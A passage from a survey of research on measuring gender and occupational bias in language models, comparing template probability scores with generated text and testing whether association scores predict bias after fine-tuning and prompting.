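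$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{120}+\frac{1}{30}} = 0.20$$

With 100,000 completions it falls to 0.02. Reading the probabilities directly takes one query and has no sampling error.

The two agree only if the program samples from the original probabilities. Many programs use a setting called the temperature, $\tau$, which changes the odds to

$$\left(\frac{P(\text{he})}{P(\text{she})}\right)^{1/\tau}$$

At a temperature of 0.5, odds of 4 to 1 in favor of "he" become 16 to 1. At temperatures near zero, the model writes "he" almost every time. Some programs also discard all but the most probable words, which can remove "she". The count therefore depends on both the model and its sampling settings.

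In a longer text, a character's gender depends on everything the model has already written. If $h$ stands for the text up to the point where the gender becomes clear, the share of female characters for job $a$ is

$$P(\text{female}\mid a) = \sum_h P(h\mid a)\,P(\text{female}\mid h,a)$$

A template test measures the last factor for one $h$ that the tester has chosen. For example, a model might give "he" four times the probability of "she" after "The mechanic said that". When the same model writes a story, it might start with a name and use "Maria" six times out of ten. The later pronouns would match the name, so 60% of the mechanics would be women, although the template suggests 20%. The two results are consistent because the model rarely writes a story in which the mechanic speaks before being named.

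Subramonian, Gautam and colleagues (2025), in *Agree to Disagree?*, measured how often probability-based and generation-based tests of misgendering disagree. Misgendering means using the wrong pronoun for a person whose pronouns the text has already given. They turned three datasets into parallel tests and ran them on six generative models. In the probability version, they filled a gap with forms of "he", "she", "they" and "xe" and checked which one made the whole passage most probable. In the generation version, the model continued the text for 50 tokens, and a program checked the first pronoun. The verdicts differed in 20.2% of cases.

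Part of this comes from sampling. The probability test always picks the best pronoun, $p^*$, but a model that writes text sometimes picks another. If the next word is a pronoun and the words after the gap don't affect the choice of $p^*$, the chance of a different pronoun is

$$\delta = 1 - \frac{P(p^*)}{\sum_p P(p)}$$

If "she" has 55% of the pronouns' probability and "he" has 45%, the test selects "she", but the model will write "he" 45% of the time.

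The other cause is that models may be unlikely to write anything like the template. In one dataset, where researchers had written the sentences, the correlations between the two verdicts ranged from −0.05 to 0.18 when the model continued from just before the gap. In another, where Subramonian and colleagues built the templates from the models' own continuations, they ranged from 0.40 to 0.76. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because verdicts based on the same text are more likely to agree, and the results in the first dataset were often lopsided, which makes a high correlation hard to reach. Still, it fits the idea that templates predict a model's writing better when they resemble it.

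Two of the researchers also read 2,400 continuations. Models often repeated the person's name or occupation instead of using a pronoun, which the automatic check counts as correct. The check also missed wrong pronouns later in the text and sometimes counted a pronoun that referred to someone else. These counting errors explain part of the disagreement between the tests.

### What instruction tuning changes

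Developers usually train a generative model further to follow instructions and give the kind of answers people prefer. Such a model replies to its input instead of continuing it. After "The nurse said that", its reply may be a question about what the user wants, and the probability of "she" as the first word of that reply reveals little about gender bias. Some interfaces let a tester write the beginning of the model's answer, which restores something like the original test.

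Another obstacle is that many commercial models return only text, or the probabilities of only a few top tokens. The tester then has to sample outputs and count the results, and cannot use the whole-sentence method, which is the closest to the original score.

Tuned models can also refuse to respond. In the study by Gnadt and colleagues, a European open model refused about 4% of prompts with stereotypes, Claude 3 Haiku 2% and the others under 1%. Refusals were more common for stereotypes about sex or violence, so the missing texts are not a random sample.

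A model may also generate text that doesn't specify a gender. Gnadt and colleagues could not classify 18% of the texts from Mistral's Nemo as male or female, mostly because the language was neutral. In English, prompts that look like a bias test make "they" more likely. A ratio of "he" to "she" does not capture such changes, so a tester should also report the share of neutral texts.

Tuning may also affect models' answers to questions about gender more than the characters in their descriptions. Gnadt and colleagues asked the eight models whether they agreed with sexist statements and with statements opposing sexism. At most 7% of the answers in each of four categories were sexist. But when they asked the models to describe, say, someone who works on a construction site, 58% to 68% of the classifiable characters had the stereotypical gender, where 50% would be balanced. The lowest figure came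 from a model included because it lacked safety training. This result gives no sign that safety training reduces such stereotypes, though one model is too few to show that it has no effect.

### Occupational bias across the stages of training

To find out what each stage of tuning does, a tester needs copies of the same model from before and after it. Gadhia and colleagues had them for OLMo 3, whose developer publishes the intermediate versions and the training data. They compared four versions:

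1. The base model, which has only had its general training.
2. The model after supervised fine-tuning, in which it learns from about 2.1 million instructions with answers.
3. The model after direct preference optimisation, in which it learns from pairs of better and worse answers.
4. The model after reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check.

Each version wrote stories about workers in 15 jobs, with and without a university degree. The prompt specified whether the worker was a man or a woman in the gender-given setting, but not in the gender-assumed setting. Gadhia and colleagues used four temperatures and collected 9,600 stories in each setting.

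The table breaks down the rise in female characters in the gender-assumed setting by stage. It gives the odds relative to the base model, after adjusting for job, education and temperature:

| Version | Odds of a female character | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 2.31 | 1.72 to 3.11 |
| Preference optimisation | 2.77 | 1.65 to 4.65 |
| Reinforcement learning | 3.14 | 2.14 to 4.62 |

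Multiplying the odds of a character being a woman by 3.14 would raise the share of women from 40% to about 68% in one job, but only from 1% to about 3% in another, so carpenters could remain almost entirely male while the model as a whole moved towards women. This calculation assumes the same shift in log odds for every job, so it can't show whether tuning weakened some stereotypes more than others. However, the shares for individual jobs also show that the most male-dominated occupations stayed male.

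The base model clearly differs from the tuned versions, but the order of the three tuned versions is unclear because their confidence intervals overlap heavily. Since the base model doesn't follow instructions, Gadhia and colleagues gave it a first-person description and the opening of a story to complete, while they asked the tuned versions to write a story. Some of the jump after supervised fine-tuning may therefore come from the change of prompt. A fairer comparison would also give the tuned versions the base model's prompt.

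The fine-tuning data don't explain the jump. Female words were only 7.7% more common than male ones. Most mentions of the 15 jobs were associated with men, which on its own would lead a tester to expect a shift in the other direction.

When the prompt specified the gender, Gadhia and colleagues compared how the model wrote about men and women. One measure was semantic diversity, the average distance between the vectors of stories from the same prompt. Each tuned version wrote more varied stories about men than the base model did, by 0.69 to 0.99 standard deviations. The increase for stories about women was 0.27 standard deviations after supervised fine-tuning and was not significant in the two later versions. The base model had written slightly more varied stories about women than about men, so tuning reversed the difference.

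Tuning also made the stories less positive, but the drop was smaller for women. Another measure, regard, uses a classifier to judge how favourably a text portrays a person. In the base model, regard was 0.20 standard deviations higher for women than for men, a much smaller gap than the 2.15 standard deviations between teachers and mechanics.

In the gender-assumed setting, tuning had a similar effect on stories about men and women. The contrast between the two settings was statistically significant for semantic diversity and sentiment, but not for regard. Counting "he" and "she" would miss these differences in the gender-given setting, because the prompt already specifies the character's gender.

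## Did the scores predict bias in fine-tuned models?

Developers usually adapt a model like BERT by adding a small classifier and fine-tuning the whole system for one task, such as recognising people's occupations or flagging abusive comments. When Kurita and colleagues warned against using BERT to filter résumés, they assumed that its associations would remain after fine-tuning. Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022), in *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*, call this assumption the bias transfer hypothesis. For template scores, it implies that if developers fine-tune two models on the same data, the one with the higher bias score before fine-tuning will treat groups less equally afterwards.

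The only direct support in the 2019 paper was a correlation of 0.207 from a single pronoun resolver. Later researchers mostly tested the hypothesis across models. They scored several models, measured how unequally each one treated groups in a task, and correlated the two sets of numbers. This takes a lot of computing, so the number of models is usually small. With $n$ models, a correlation $r$ is significant at the 5% level only if

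$$|r| > \frac{t}{\sqrt{n-2+t^2}}$$

where $t$ is the critical value of the t distribution with $n-2$ degrees of freedom. For the numbers of models in the studies below, this gives:

| Models | Smallest significant correlation |
|---|---|
| 5 | 0.88 |
| 12 | 0.58 |
| 13 | 0.55 |
| 19 | 0.46 |
| 28 | 0.37 |

If the true correlation were 0.5, a study of 13 models would fail to detect it about six times out of ten. The formula also assumes that the models are independent, but the base and large versions of BERT share a design and training text, so the real threshold is probably higher. A non-significant result from such a study is therefore weak evidence that the scores predict nothing.

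### Nineteen models, but no occupations

Cao and colleagues compared 19 models, including BERT, RoBERTa, ALBERT and several versions of GPT-2. They used the reversed form of the increased log probability score, with pleasant and unpleasant words instead of occupations as attributes. For each model, they took the variance of the scores across groups, which measures how far apart the groups' scores are but not which group has the worse scores.

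They compared this with four measures of bias in tasks. Two came from classifiers that detect toxic comments or hate speech, and measured how often the classifier wrongly flags harmless text that mentions a group. For the other two, the models continued sentences from Wikipedia about people of different groups, and separate classifiers rated the toxicity and sentiment of the results. ALBERT, XLNet and DistilRoBERTa were unsuitable for writing text, so only 12 models remained for these two measures. The p-values below follow from the correlations and the number of models:

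| Task measure, gender | Models | Correlation | p (two-sided) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity detection | 19 | 0.26 | 0.28 |
| Hate speech detection | 19 | 0.10 | 0.68 |
| Toxicity of generated text | 12 | −0.28 | 0.38 |
| Sentiment of generated text | 12 | 0.54 | 0.07 |

None of the four correlations is significant, although the last would be in a one-sided test. It is also the one we would most expect to be high, because both measures concern sentiment. But Cao and colleagues did not fine-tune the models for the writing tasks, so this correlation is not evidence about whether associations survive fine-tuning. The two correlations from fine-tuned classifiers are close to zero.

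The results for other groups were just as mixed. For race, the correlation with hate speech detection was 0.73, which is unlikely to be due to chance with 19 models, but the correlation with toxicity detection was −0.37. For religion, all four correlations were negative, from −0.37 to −0.58. Models with larger differences between religions in their scores therefore tended to have smaller differences in their behaviour, the opposite of what the hypothesis predicts.

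Cao and colleagues suspected that the measures often disagreed because they measured different things. They tested this by replacing the pleasant and unpleasant words in CEAT, the cosine-based test, with toxic and non-toxic words from the comments dataset. For gender, CEAT's correlation with the toxicity of generated text rose from 0.21 to 0.91, while its correlation with sentiment fell from −0.03 to −0.46. They did not repeat this with the log probability score, but the result suggests that a test with pleasant words is a poor guide to what a test with occupations would predict.

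The task measures also have problems. When Cao and colleagues had GPT-2 continue five prompts about Islam, a classifier rated 4.6% of the texts as negative at a temperature of 0.5 and 15.6% at a temperature of 1. A bias score can hardly predict a measure that depends so much on the temperature the tester chooses.

### Text about women and text by women

In *On the Independence of Association Bias and Empirical Fairness in Language Models*, Cabello, Jørgensen and Søgaard (2023) computed the log probability bias score for "he" and "she" with 60 occupations, half stereotypically male and half stereotypically female. They compared it with differences in how well models work for male and female users.

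Their measure came from an earlier study in which people of different genders, ages, races and education levels filled gaps in sentences such as "After waiting three hours, Cal whined and started to [MASK]." Cabello and colleagues measured how often a model's most probable word matched the choice of each group, and subtracted the figure for women from the figure for men. In 12 of the 13 models the difference was positive, so they agreed slightly more often with men. These are some of the results:

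| Model | Average bias score | Gap between male and female users (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-base (uncased) | 0.86 | 0.69 |
| BERT-large (cased) | −1.10 | −0.07 |
| DistilBERT | −0.46 | 1.63 |
| RoBERTa-base | −2.32 | 0.14 |
| ALBERT-base | −7.02 | 0.74 |

RoBERTa-base had one of the largest scores and one of the smallest gaps, while DistilBERT had a small score and the largest gap. Cabello and colleagues report only the sign of each correlation. Their figures for all 13 models give a correlation of −0.04 between the size of the score and the size of the gap. It is also −0.04 without ALBERT-base, whose score is far from the rest. With so few models, however, the 95% confidence interval is wide, from about −0.58 to 0.52.

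A more serious problem is that Cabello and colleagues averaged the bias score over all 60 jobs, so scores for stereotypically male and female jobs cancel out. A model that scored +3 for every male job and −3 for every female job would average zero, the same as a model without any stereotypes. The average mainly reflects the model's zero point, which depends on the masked sentence. ALBERT-base's average of −7.02 would mean that naming a job multiplies the odds of "she" against "he" by about 1,100 on average. A strange prior is a much more likely explanation for this than a learned association between nearly all jobs and women. Subtracting the average for the female jobs from the average for the male jobs would have given a better summary of stereotypes and removed most of the prior's influence.

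The experiment also used the models without fine-tuning, since masked language models are already trained to fill gaps. It therefore doesn't test whether bias transfers to a new task, and its average score is a poor measure of stereotypes about jobs.

Their theoretical argument is stronger. Suppose a country has four groups, from the north, east, west and south, and a program rates the sentiment of what they write. Everyone uses the same positive, neutral and negative words, but each group also uses the name of one other group as an insult. Southerners use "northern" this way, and northerners never use the word. A program trained on these texts will associate "northern" with negative sentiment, which is a bias against northerners as template tests measure it.

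If a developer removes this association, the program's associations become fairer to one group, but its performance may get worse for southerners, because it loses a clue it needed to interpret their texts. Its performance does not improve for northerners, because their texts never contained the word.

Cabello and colleagues conclude that removing a bias in how a model represents a group helps users from that group only if they use the relevant words more often than others do, or differently. They call this condition the in-group affinity assumption and cite several counterexamples. On Twitter, Democrats mentioned Trump and the Republican party more often than Republicans did. On Chinese social media, the names of male pop stars were among the best clues that a user was a young woman. The assumption does hold for insults that a group has reclaimed, since members use them differently from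 outsiders.

The thought experiment shows that one kind of bias can occur without the other, though not how often this happens. It also separates how models treat text about a group, which Cao and colleagues measured in classifiers, from how well models perform on text by a group, which Cabello and colleagues measured. Many studies mix these up. The distinction matters less for the résumé filter in the original warning, because applicants write résumés about themselves. An association between men and programming could affect how the filter reads a résumé, whether or not women write about programming differently from men.

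### Predicting jobs from biographies

In this research, the task closest to résumé filtering is predicting a person's occupation from a short biography. The usual dataset, Bias in Bios, contains about 400,000 online biographies from 28 occupations. The sentence that names the job is removed, so the classifier has to infer the job from the rest. For each occupation, the tester compares how often the classifier correctly identifies the women and the men who hold it. If it recognised 65% of the male surgeons but only 50% of the female ones, an employer who used it to search for surgeons would overlook a larger share of the women.

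Delobelle and colleagues fine-tuned five models on these biographies, including BERT, RoBERTa and DistilBERT, and correlated the gaps with several intrinsic measures. They found a strong correlation with Tan and Celis's version of SEAT, which uses the vector of the inserted word, and a weaker one with CrowS-Pairs, but they concluded that existing measures do not correlate with unfair allocation in tasks. With five models, even a correlation of 0.8 would not be statistically significant, so the study is weak evidence for either finding.

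They advised practitioners to combine Tan and Celis's measure with one that doesn't use vectors, such as the log probability bias score, and to test the finished system as well. They recommended the log probability score because it avoids the choice between different vectors, not because it had predicted the gaps.

### When both tests use the same words

Static word embeddings offer a way around the shortage of models. They are cheap to train, so a researcher can make dozens of versions with different amounts of bias. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues did this for their 2020 paper, using two embedding methods, word2vec and fastText. They changed the bias in two ways:

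- **Before training**, they removed some sentences from the training text. Removing stereotypical sentences such as "She was a talented housekeeper" lowers the bias, and removing sentences that go against the stereotype raises it.
- **After training**, they moved the vectors themselves, for example pushing "she" and "housekeeper" apart or pulling them closer together.

They then measured each version with WEAT and used it in systems for coreference resolution and hate speech detection. In most cases, in both English and Spanish, WEAT scores did not rise and fall with application bias, as they should have if WEAT predicted it. The main exception was coreference resolution with word2vec, where the correlation was moderate and positive. This correlation disappeared with fastText, which builds a word's vector partly from fragments shared with other words, so changes to one word affect others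 unpredictably.

But the two tests measured different stereotypes. The coreference test, WinoBias, checks whether a system links "he" more readily to a physician and "she" to a secretary. The WEAT lists contrast careers with families, mathematics with the arts, and science with the arts. A model's association of mathematics with men can be much stronger or weaker than its association of secretaries with women.

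Katô and Miyao (2024), in *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings*, repeated the English experiments with matching words. For coreference resolution, they ran WEAT on the occupations in WinoBias and on "he", "him", "she" and "her". They made 45 embeddings with each method and compared the rankings by WEAT and by the bias of the finished system. The table gives the range of correlations over their six versions of the coreference measure:

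| Words used in WEAT | word2vec | fastText |
|---|---|---|
| Occupations and pronouns from WinoBias | 0.83 to 0.91 | 0.88 to 0.91 |
| Career and family | −0.11 to 0.09 | −0.20 to −0.09 |
| Mathematics and arts | −0.13 to 0.11 | −0.22 to −0.08 |
| Science and arts | −0.16 to 0.07 | −0.21 to −0.10 |

This is the best evidence that an association score can predict how a system behaves, and it overturns the earlier result for coreference resolution. But it doesn't show that matching the words in the two tests was enough. Katô and Miyao also used related words to change the bias in the embeddings. In the first row they moved the embeddings of occupations and pronouns, and in the other rows those of words about careers, science and the arts. The correlations in the other rows may be low partly because these changes hardly affected the words that matter in WinoBias.

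The conditions were also unusually favourable. Some embeddings were deliberately made much more biased than any a developer would use, and a wide range of bias makes a correlation easier to find. The coreference system also kept the embeddings frozen, so its training could not undo the changes made to them, whereas fine-tuning a model like BERT normally changes the whole model.

Taking the words from the tweets themselves did not help with hate speech. Katô and Miyao did this for hateful and harmless words and for words typical of each group, but the correlations ranged from −0.14 to 0.33 for gender and from −0.23 to 0.24 for race. Katô and Miyao suggest that the tasks differ in kind. A coreference system has to link a pronoun to an occupation, which is very close to what WEAT measures. A hate speech detector has to judge a whole tweet, which can contain a hateful word without being hateful.

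A system can still be biased at a score of zero, even if the scores correlate well with bias. With word2vec, embeddings with neutral WEAT scores still produced coreference systems whose F1 scores were about 0.1 higher on stereotypical sentences than on the others. Katô and Miyao therefore warn against using WEAT instead of testing the finished system.

### Comparing jobs within one model

Since the log probability bias score is better at comparing jobs than at comparing models, a fairer test of it would ask whether the jobs with the strongest scores are also those with the largest gaps. Steed and colleagues did this with RoBERTa and the 28 occupations in the biographies. They scored each job with the original template and others from BEC-Pro, using "he" and "she". Then they fine-tuned RoBERTa on biographies from which all pronouns had been removed, and computed a ratio for each job $a$:

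$$R(a) = \frac{\text{share of women in job } a \text{ whom the classifier recognises}}{\text{share of men in job } a \text{ whom the classifier recognises}}$$

The classifier recognised male surgeons 1.3 times as often as female ones, so the ratio for surgeons was about 0.77. (Steed and colleagues speak of biographies with "she" or "he" rather than of women and men, since they only know the pronouns.)

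Across the 28 jobs, the bias scores had a correlation of 0.43 with the logarithms of these ratios (p = 0.022, 95% confidence interval about 0.07 to 0.69). The classifier thus tended to recognise women relatively well in jobs that RoBERTa had associated with women before fine-tuning. The correlation is moderate and its margin of error is wide, but it is the most direct evidence that Kurita and colleagues' score, used with occupations, predicts anything about a fine-tuned model.

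Steed and colleagues suspected that the correlation had a simpler cause. The biographies used for fine-tuning contain many female nurses and few female surgeons, and so does the text on which RoBERTa was first trained. A classifier could learn the pattern from the biographies alone. To test this, they fitted a regression with both explanations:

$$\ln R = \beta_0 + \beta_1 B + \beta_2\,\pi + \text{template effects}$$

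Here $B$ is the bias score, with positive values for a shift towards "she", and $\pi$ is the share of women among the job's biographies. For the ordinary version of RoBERTa, the results were:

| | Score only | Score and share of women |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient of the bias score | 0.043 | −0.068 |
| Coefficient of the share of women | – | 0.485 |
| Variation explained | 3% | 50% |

Once the regression includes the share of women, the bias score's coefficient is negative, the opposite of what was expected. An increase of ten percentage points in the share of women goes with a ratio about 5% higher. The score alone accounts for only 3% of the variation, while a correlation of 0.43 corresponds to 18%, probably because the regression treats each template separately. The negative coefficient is weak evidence, because the regression's 140 rows contain only 28 outcomes, each job's ratio repeated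 five times, and the standard errors are therefore probably too small.

A score can be a useful predictor without being a cause. A correlation of 0.43 is of some use to a tester who has only the pretrained model. But a developer who is about to fine-tune a model already has the fine-tuning data, and counting the women and men in each job is easier than running templates and predicts the gaps much better.

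### Lowering the score before fine-tuning

If associations cause unequal treatment, reducing them before fine-tuning should reduce the gaps afterwards. Steed and colleagues tried several changes to RoBERTa: adding random noise to its word embeddings, replacing all its trained weights with random ones, and applying SentDebias, which estimates the directions in the embeddings that correspond to gender and subtracts them. In another test, they left the model unchanged and balanced the biographies so that each job had equal numbers of women and men.

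The table shows how closely the results for the 28 jobs resembled those of the unmodified model. A correlation near 1 means the pattern across jobs stayed the same.

| Change | Bias scores before fine-tuning | Gaps after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Random weights (no pretraining) | −0.08 | 0.93 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.29 | 0.90 |
| Uniform noise | 0.90 | 0.67 |
| SentDebias at its highest setting | 0.87 | 0.96 |
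| Balanced biographies | – | 0.94 |

The model with random weights (first row) had learned no stereotypes, and its bias scores were unrelated to those of the real RoBERTa. Yet after training on the biographies, it showed almost the same pattern of gaps as the real RoBERTa. Uniform noise left the pattern of scores nearly intact but changed the gaps more than any other intervention did. We would expect neither result under the bias transfer hypothesis.

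These correlations describe the pattern of the gaps, not their size, so they would still have been 1 if an intervention had halved every gap. But Steed and colleagues also report that SentDebias left the sizes mostly unchanged, and that the classifier still recognised male surgeons 1.3 times as often as female ones at every setting. The highest setting, $\gamma = 50$, was extreme. The method subtracts $\gamma$ times the gender component from each vector, so a component $c$ becomes $(1-\gamma)c$. At the normal setting of 1 it disappears, and at 50 it becomes $-49c$. Fine-tuning evidently restored the usual gaps even from there.

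The last row complicates the explanation based on the fine-tuning data. The share of women in each job predicted the gaps well, but equalising the shares hardly changed the gaps. Steed and colleagues point out that balancing the numbers doesn't change what the biographies say. For example, if female surgeons describe their work in different words from male surgeons, a classifier may still recognise them less reliably. In that case, the share of women would indicate such differences without causing them.

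Pretraining had more influence on a second task, detecting toxic comments. RoBERTa classified the word "gay" as toxic. When Steed and colleagues removed every mention of identity groups from the fine-tuning data, the pattern of false alarms stayed almost the same in the pretrained model (a correlation of 0.93 with the original), but not in the model with random weights (0.09). The pretrained model's prejudice could then only have come from its original training text. The bias transfer hypothesis therefore seems to hold for some words and tasks, although this experiment measured associations with negative sentiment rather than associations between gender and occupations. When the researchers replaced that measure with one similar to the log probability score, its effect was positive but not significant.

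### Do models relearn what developers remove?

Kaneko, Bollegala and Okazaki (2022), in *Debiasing isn't enough!*, tested more models and methods. They made three debiased versions of each of seven masked language models, giving 28 models including the originals. One method removed gender information from the models' internal vectors, one trained them further on text with the genders swapped, and one trained them further with more dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a model during training. The second method closely resembles the one that Bartl and colleagues had used on BERT without testing it in an application.

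They measured each version with three intrinsic tests based on StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, and then fine-tuned it for three tasks. Besides the biographies, these were:

- **Sentence similarity.** The system rates how similar "A nurse is walking" is to "A woman is walking" and to "A man is walking". The two ratings should be equal.
- **Inference.** As in the earlier example of the accountant who bought a car, the right answer is always "neutral", and the system should give it equally often for men and women.

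All three methods lowered bias on the intrinsic tests. After fine-tuning, the debiased models generally had less bias in the similarity task but more in the other two. For one version of BERT-base, the method that removes gender information improved all three intrinsic scores and worsened all three task scores.

Kaneko and colleagues also computed Kendall's $\tau$, which compares the rankings of the 28 models. It is the share of pairs of models that two measures put in the same order, minus the share that they put in opposite orders. These are the values with the intrinsic scores taken before fine-tuning, with an asterisk for p < 0.05:

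| Task | StereoSet | CrowS-Pairs | AUL with attention weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies | −0.02 | −0.17 | −0.20 |
| Sentence similarity | 0.53* | −0.08 | 0.24 |
| Inference | 0.22 | 0.16 | 0.30* |

A value of 0.53 means the measures agree on about 76% of the pairs, and −0.20 means they agree on 40%, less than chance. Repeating the intrinsic tests on the fine-tuned models improved only three of the nine values, and only one was then significant. The 28 models are based on only seven originals, with four versions of each, so the asterisks probably overstate the evidence.

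None of these tests is the log probability bias score. Kaneko and colleagues cite Kurita and colleagues for the "ILPS" figures they give for the three sets of training data, but each figure is just the logarithm of the ratio of female to male words, calculated without a model or a prior. For the biographies, 20,720 female and 35,412 male words give about −0.53.

The figures support their explanation of why debiasing fails. Male words were more common in all three datasets, most of all in the one for inference. Labels can also add bias if annotators tend to say that "A nurse is walking" implies "A woman is walking". Kaneko and colleagues tested two models after every 500 steps of fine-tuning, found that bias grew in both the original and the debiased versions, and concluded that models relearn the biases. But part of the growth may occur simply because a classifier that has barely learned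 to recognise surgeons can't yet recognise male surgeons much better than female ones.

Jin, Barbieri and colleagues (2020), in *On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning*, had reached the opposite conclusion. They first fine-tuned RoBERTa on a task while reducing bias, and kept everything but the classifier. They then added a new classifier and fine-tuned the model on new data without trying to reduce bias. They report that the resulting model was less biased in hate speech detection, toxicity detection, occupation prediction and coreference resolution.

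One of their experiments used two halves of a collection of posts from the social network Gab, with labels for hate speech. In the first round, they penalised the model for relying on words such as "Muslim" or "black". These are the results on the second half:

| | One round, no mitigation | Two rounds, no mitigation | Mitigation in the first round | One round, with mitigation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
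| F1 score for detecting hate speech | 37.9 | 42.4 | 43.8 | 38.1 |
| Extra false alarms for groups, Gab posts | 35.6 | 37.4 | 34.3 | 18.7 |
| Differences in false alarms between groups, template sentences | 21.5 | 17.7 | 10.0 | 4.8 |
| Accuracy on harmless newspaper sentences about groups | 68.6 | 75.4 | 81.4 | 84.1 |

The second and third columns show how much of the effect carried over. On the template sentences, the differences between groups fell by more than 40%. On the Gab posts, the improvement was only about three points, no larger than the variation between runs. Reducing bias in the final round worked better on all three measures. This experiment was also the easiest case for transfer, because both rounds used the same task and kind of text.

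Kaneko and colleagues object that Jin and colleagues tested a single model and only two datasets on gender stereotypes. The studies also differ in method. Steed and colleagues, like Kaneko and colleagues, reduced the associations in a general-purpose model and then trained it for a task, whereas Jin and colleagues reduced unequal behaviour in a task and then trained the model for the same task or another one. For gender, Jin and colleagues trained a second classifier to guess the gender from the model's internal vectors, and trained the model to make that classifier fail. Steed and colleagues see no contradiction with their own results, since in both cases fine-tuning can overwrite what a model learned earlier. Jin and colleagues did not check whether their method lowered any association score, so their success is not evidence that lowering such a score makes a classifier fairer.

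Researchers still debias small models and judge the result largely by intrinsic tests. In *Context-Aware Counterfactual Data Augmentation for Gender Bias Mitigation in Language Models*, Parihar, Parde and colleagues (2026) swapped the genders in news commentary and had a larger model, Llama 3 8B, rewrite the sentences with more context. They discarded the sentences whose meaning appeared most uncertain when measured with the small model, and trained that model on the rest. They tested BERT and GPT-2 on StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs as well as on biographies, sentence similarity and inference. They measured bias in the other three models, DistilBERT, T5 and Llama 3.2 1B, with only StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs. They argue that debiasing a model's representations can directly benefit many applications built on it, an assumption that the experiments of 2022 had put in doubt.

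## Do association scores predict what prompted models write and decide?

Most people now use language models by prompting them, which leaves the weights unchanged. A prompted model still has all its earlier associations when it writes a story or rates an applicant, whereas fine-tuning can overwrite them. We might therefore expect association scores to predict the behaviour of prompted models better than that of fine-tuned ones.

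The evidence is mixed, partly because studies have tested two different things. Some compare jobs within one model to see whether those with the strongest associations also get the most biased output. Others compare models to see whether the one with the strongest associations also produces the most biased output. All of them replaced the log probability bias score, which needs a masked language model, with measures such as next-word probabilities and forced choices.

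### Bedtime stories, personas and language exercises

Lum and colleagues tested whether short gender tests can identify the model that writes the least biased longer texts. They used the 40 occupations in WinoBias and had models write three kinds of text about each:

- a bedtime story about a child who grows up to do the job
- a persona, which is a short profile of an imaginary user of a software product
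- a simple paragraph for someone learning English

The first version of the study, from 2024, covered three sizes of Llama 2 and four of Flan-PaLM. Each Llama model wrote 30 texts per job and task, and each Flan-PaLM model wrote 64. Lum and colleagues classified each text as male or female by the majority of its gendered pronouns and dropped texts that had none.

They then computed the same three metrics for the short tests and the longer texts. With $p_m(a)$ and $p_f(a)$ for the male and female shares for job $a$, and $n$ for the number of jobs, two of them are:

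$$\text{neutrality} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_a \big|p_m(a)-p_f(a)\big| \qquad\qquad \text{skew} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_a \big(p_m(a)-p_f(a)\big)$$

Neutrality measures the distance from an equal split in each job. Skew measures the overall lean towards men, so male and female jobs can cancel out. The third metric, stereotype, measures how much more often the gender matches the job's stereotype than contradicts it.

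Among the Llama models, the one with 13 billion parameters had the least bias on all three metrics in the short tests. In the longer texts, it had the least bias in only two of nine comparisons, one for each combination of metric and task (neutrality in the language exercises and skew in the bedtime stories). Picking one of the three models at random would be right in three of the nine on average. The results for Flan-PaLM were similar. Results also tended to differ across the three writing tasks, so even a test based on bedtime stories would be a poor guide to bias in personas.

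This is good evidence that the short tests are not a dependable way to choose a model, but it can't rule out a moderate relationship. All nine Llama comparisons concern the same choice among three models, and all three metrics are calculated from the same texts. The longer tests also contain sampling error. With 30 texts per job, a perfectly balanced model would have a neutrality score of about 0.15 by chance, since 18 male and 12 female texts count as a difference of 0.2. In the 2025 version of their paper, Lum and colleagues conclude that there may not yet be evidence to treat standard benchmarks as "reliable proxies of real-world biases".

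### Surnames and matched decisions

Abdullah X (2026), in *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage*, compared associations with decisions about people. The study concerns social class in Chile, so it is only indirect evidence about gender and occupations. It used ten surnames associated with the elite, ten common ones, and ten rare ones. The rare surnames tested whether models simply treat unusual names as prestigious.

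To measure associations, Abdullah X had eight models distribute 100 probability points over outcomes of different status, such as more and less prestigious universities. The association score is the average number of points for high-status outcomes with elite surnames, minus the average with common ones. For the decisions, the models scored 192 invented profiles for academic selection, hiring, research fellowships and legal aid. The versions of each profile differed only in the name. These are the differences between elite and common surnames:

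| Model | Association (points) | Decision (score points) | Decision (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 62.10 | −0.010 | 0.000 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 53.60 | 0.052 | 0.002 |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 41.75 | −0.068 | −0.002 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 40.80 | −1.365 | −0.049 |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | 36.85 | 0.536 | 0.031 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 10.00 | −0.026 | −0.021 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 7.00 | 0.146 | 0.095 |
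| GPT-5.4 Nano | 6.00 | −1.266 | −0.034 |

The associations were significant in all models except GPT-5.4 Nano, but the effects on decisions were tiny. For five models, Abdullah X could conclude that the effect was within 0.1 standard deviations of zero, a limit set in advance. The confidence intervals for the two GPT models were too wide for that conclusion, and Llama 4 Maverick had a small effect in favour of elite names.

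Across the eight models, association and decision effects had a correlation of 0.20 (p = 0.63). The 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.59 to 0.79, which is too wide to show whether the true correlation is positive or negative. The 0.20 is based on raw score points, but the models used the scoring scale very differently. The sign changes with the standardised effects in the last column, which give a correlation of −0.19.

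The near-zero effects on decisions are more informative than the correlation because they mean there was hardly any unequal treatment to predict. Gemini's 62-point association would have been a misleading basis for inferring discrimination in these decisions.

The design of the task may explain this. Each profile contained four kinds of relevant evidence, and the main version of the task told the model how to weight them. Gemini's scores had a rank correlation of 0.996 with a score calculated directly from the evidence, so the surname could have had little effect on how it ranked the profiles. Abdullah X also removed the weights from the instructions, and no difference between elite and common surnames remained significant after correction for multiple tests. But the profiles still contained the evidence, and real applications are often harder to compare.

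### The same sentences as raw text and as prompts

The strongest evidence that associations carry over comes from Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues (2025), in *Bias after Prompting*. They tested two versions of Llama 3, Falcon 40B and Mistral 7B on the WinoBias sentences, in which a pronoun could refer to either of two workers. In half of the sentences, the grammar allows both readings. For each occupation $a$, they computed a selection bias:

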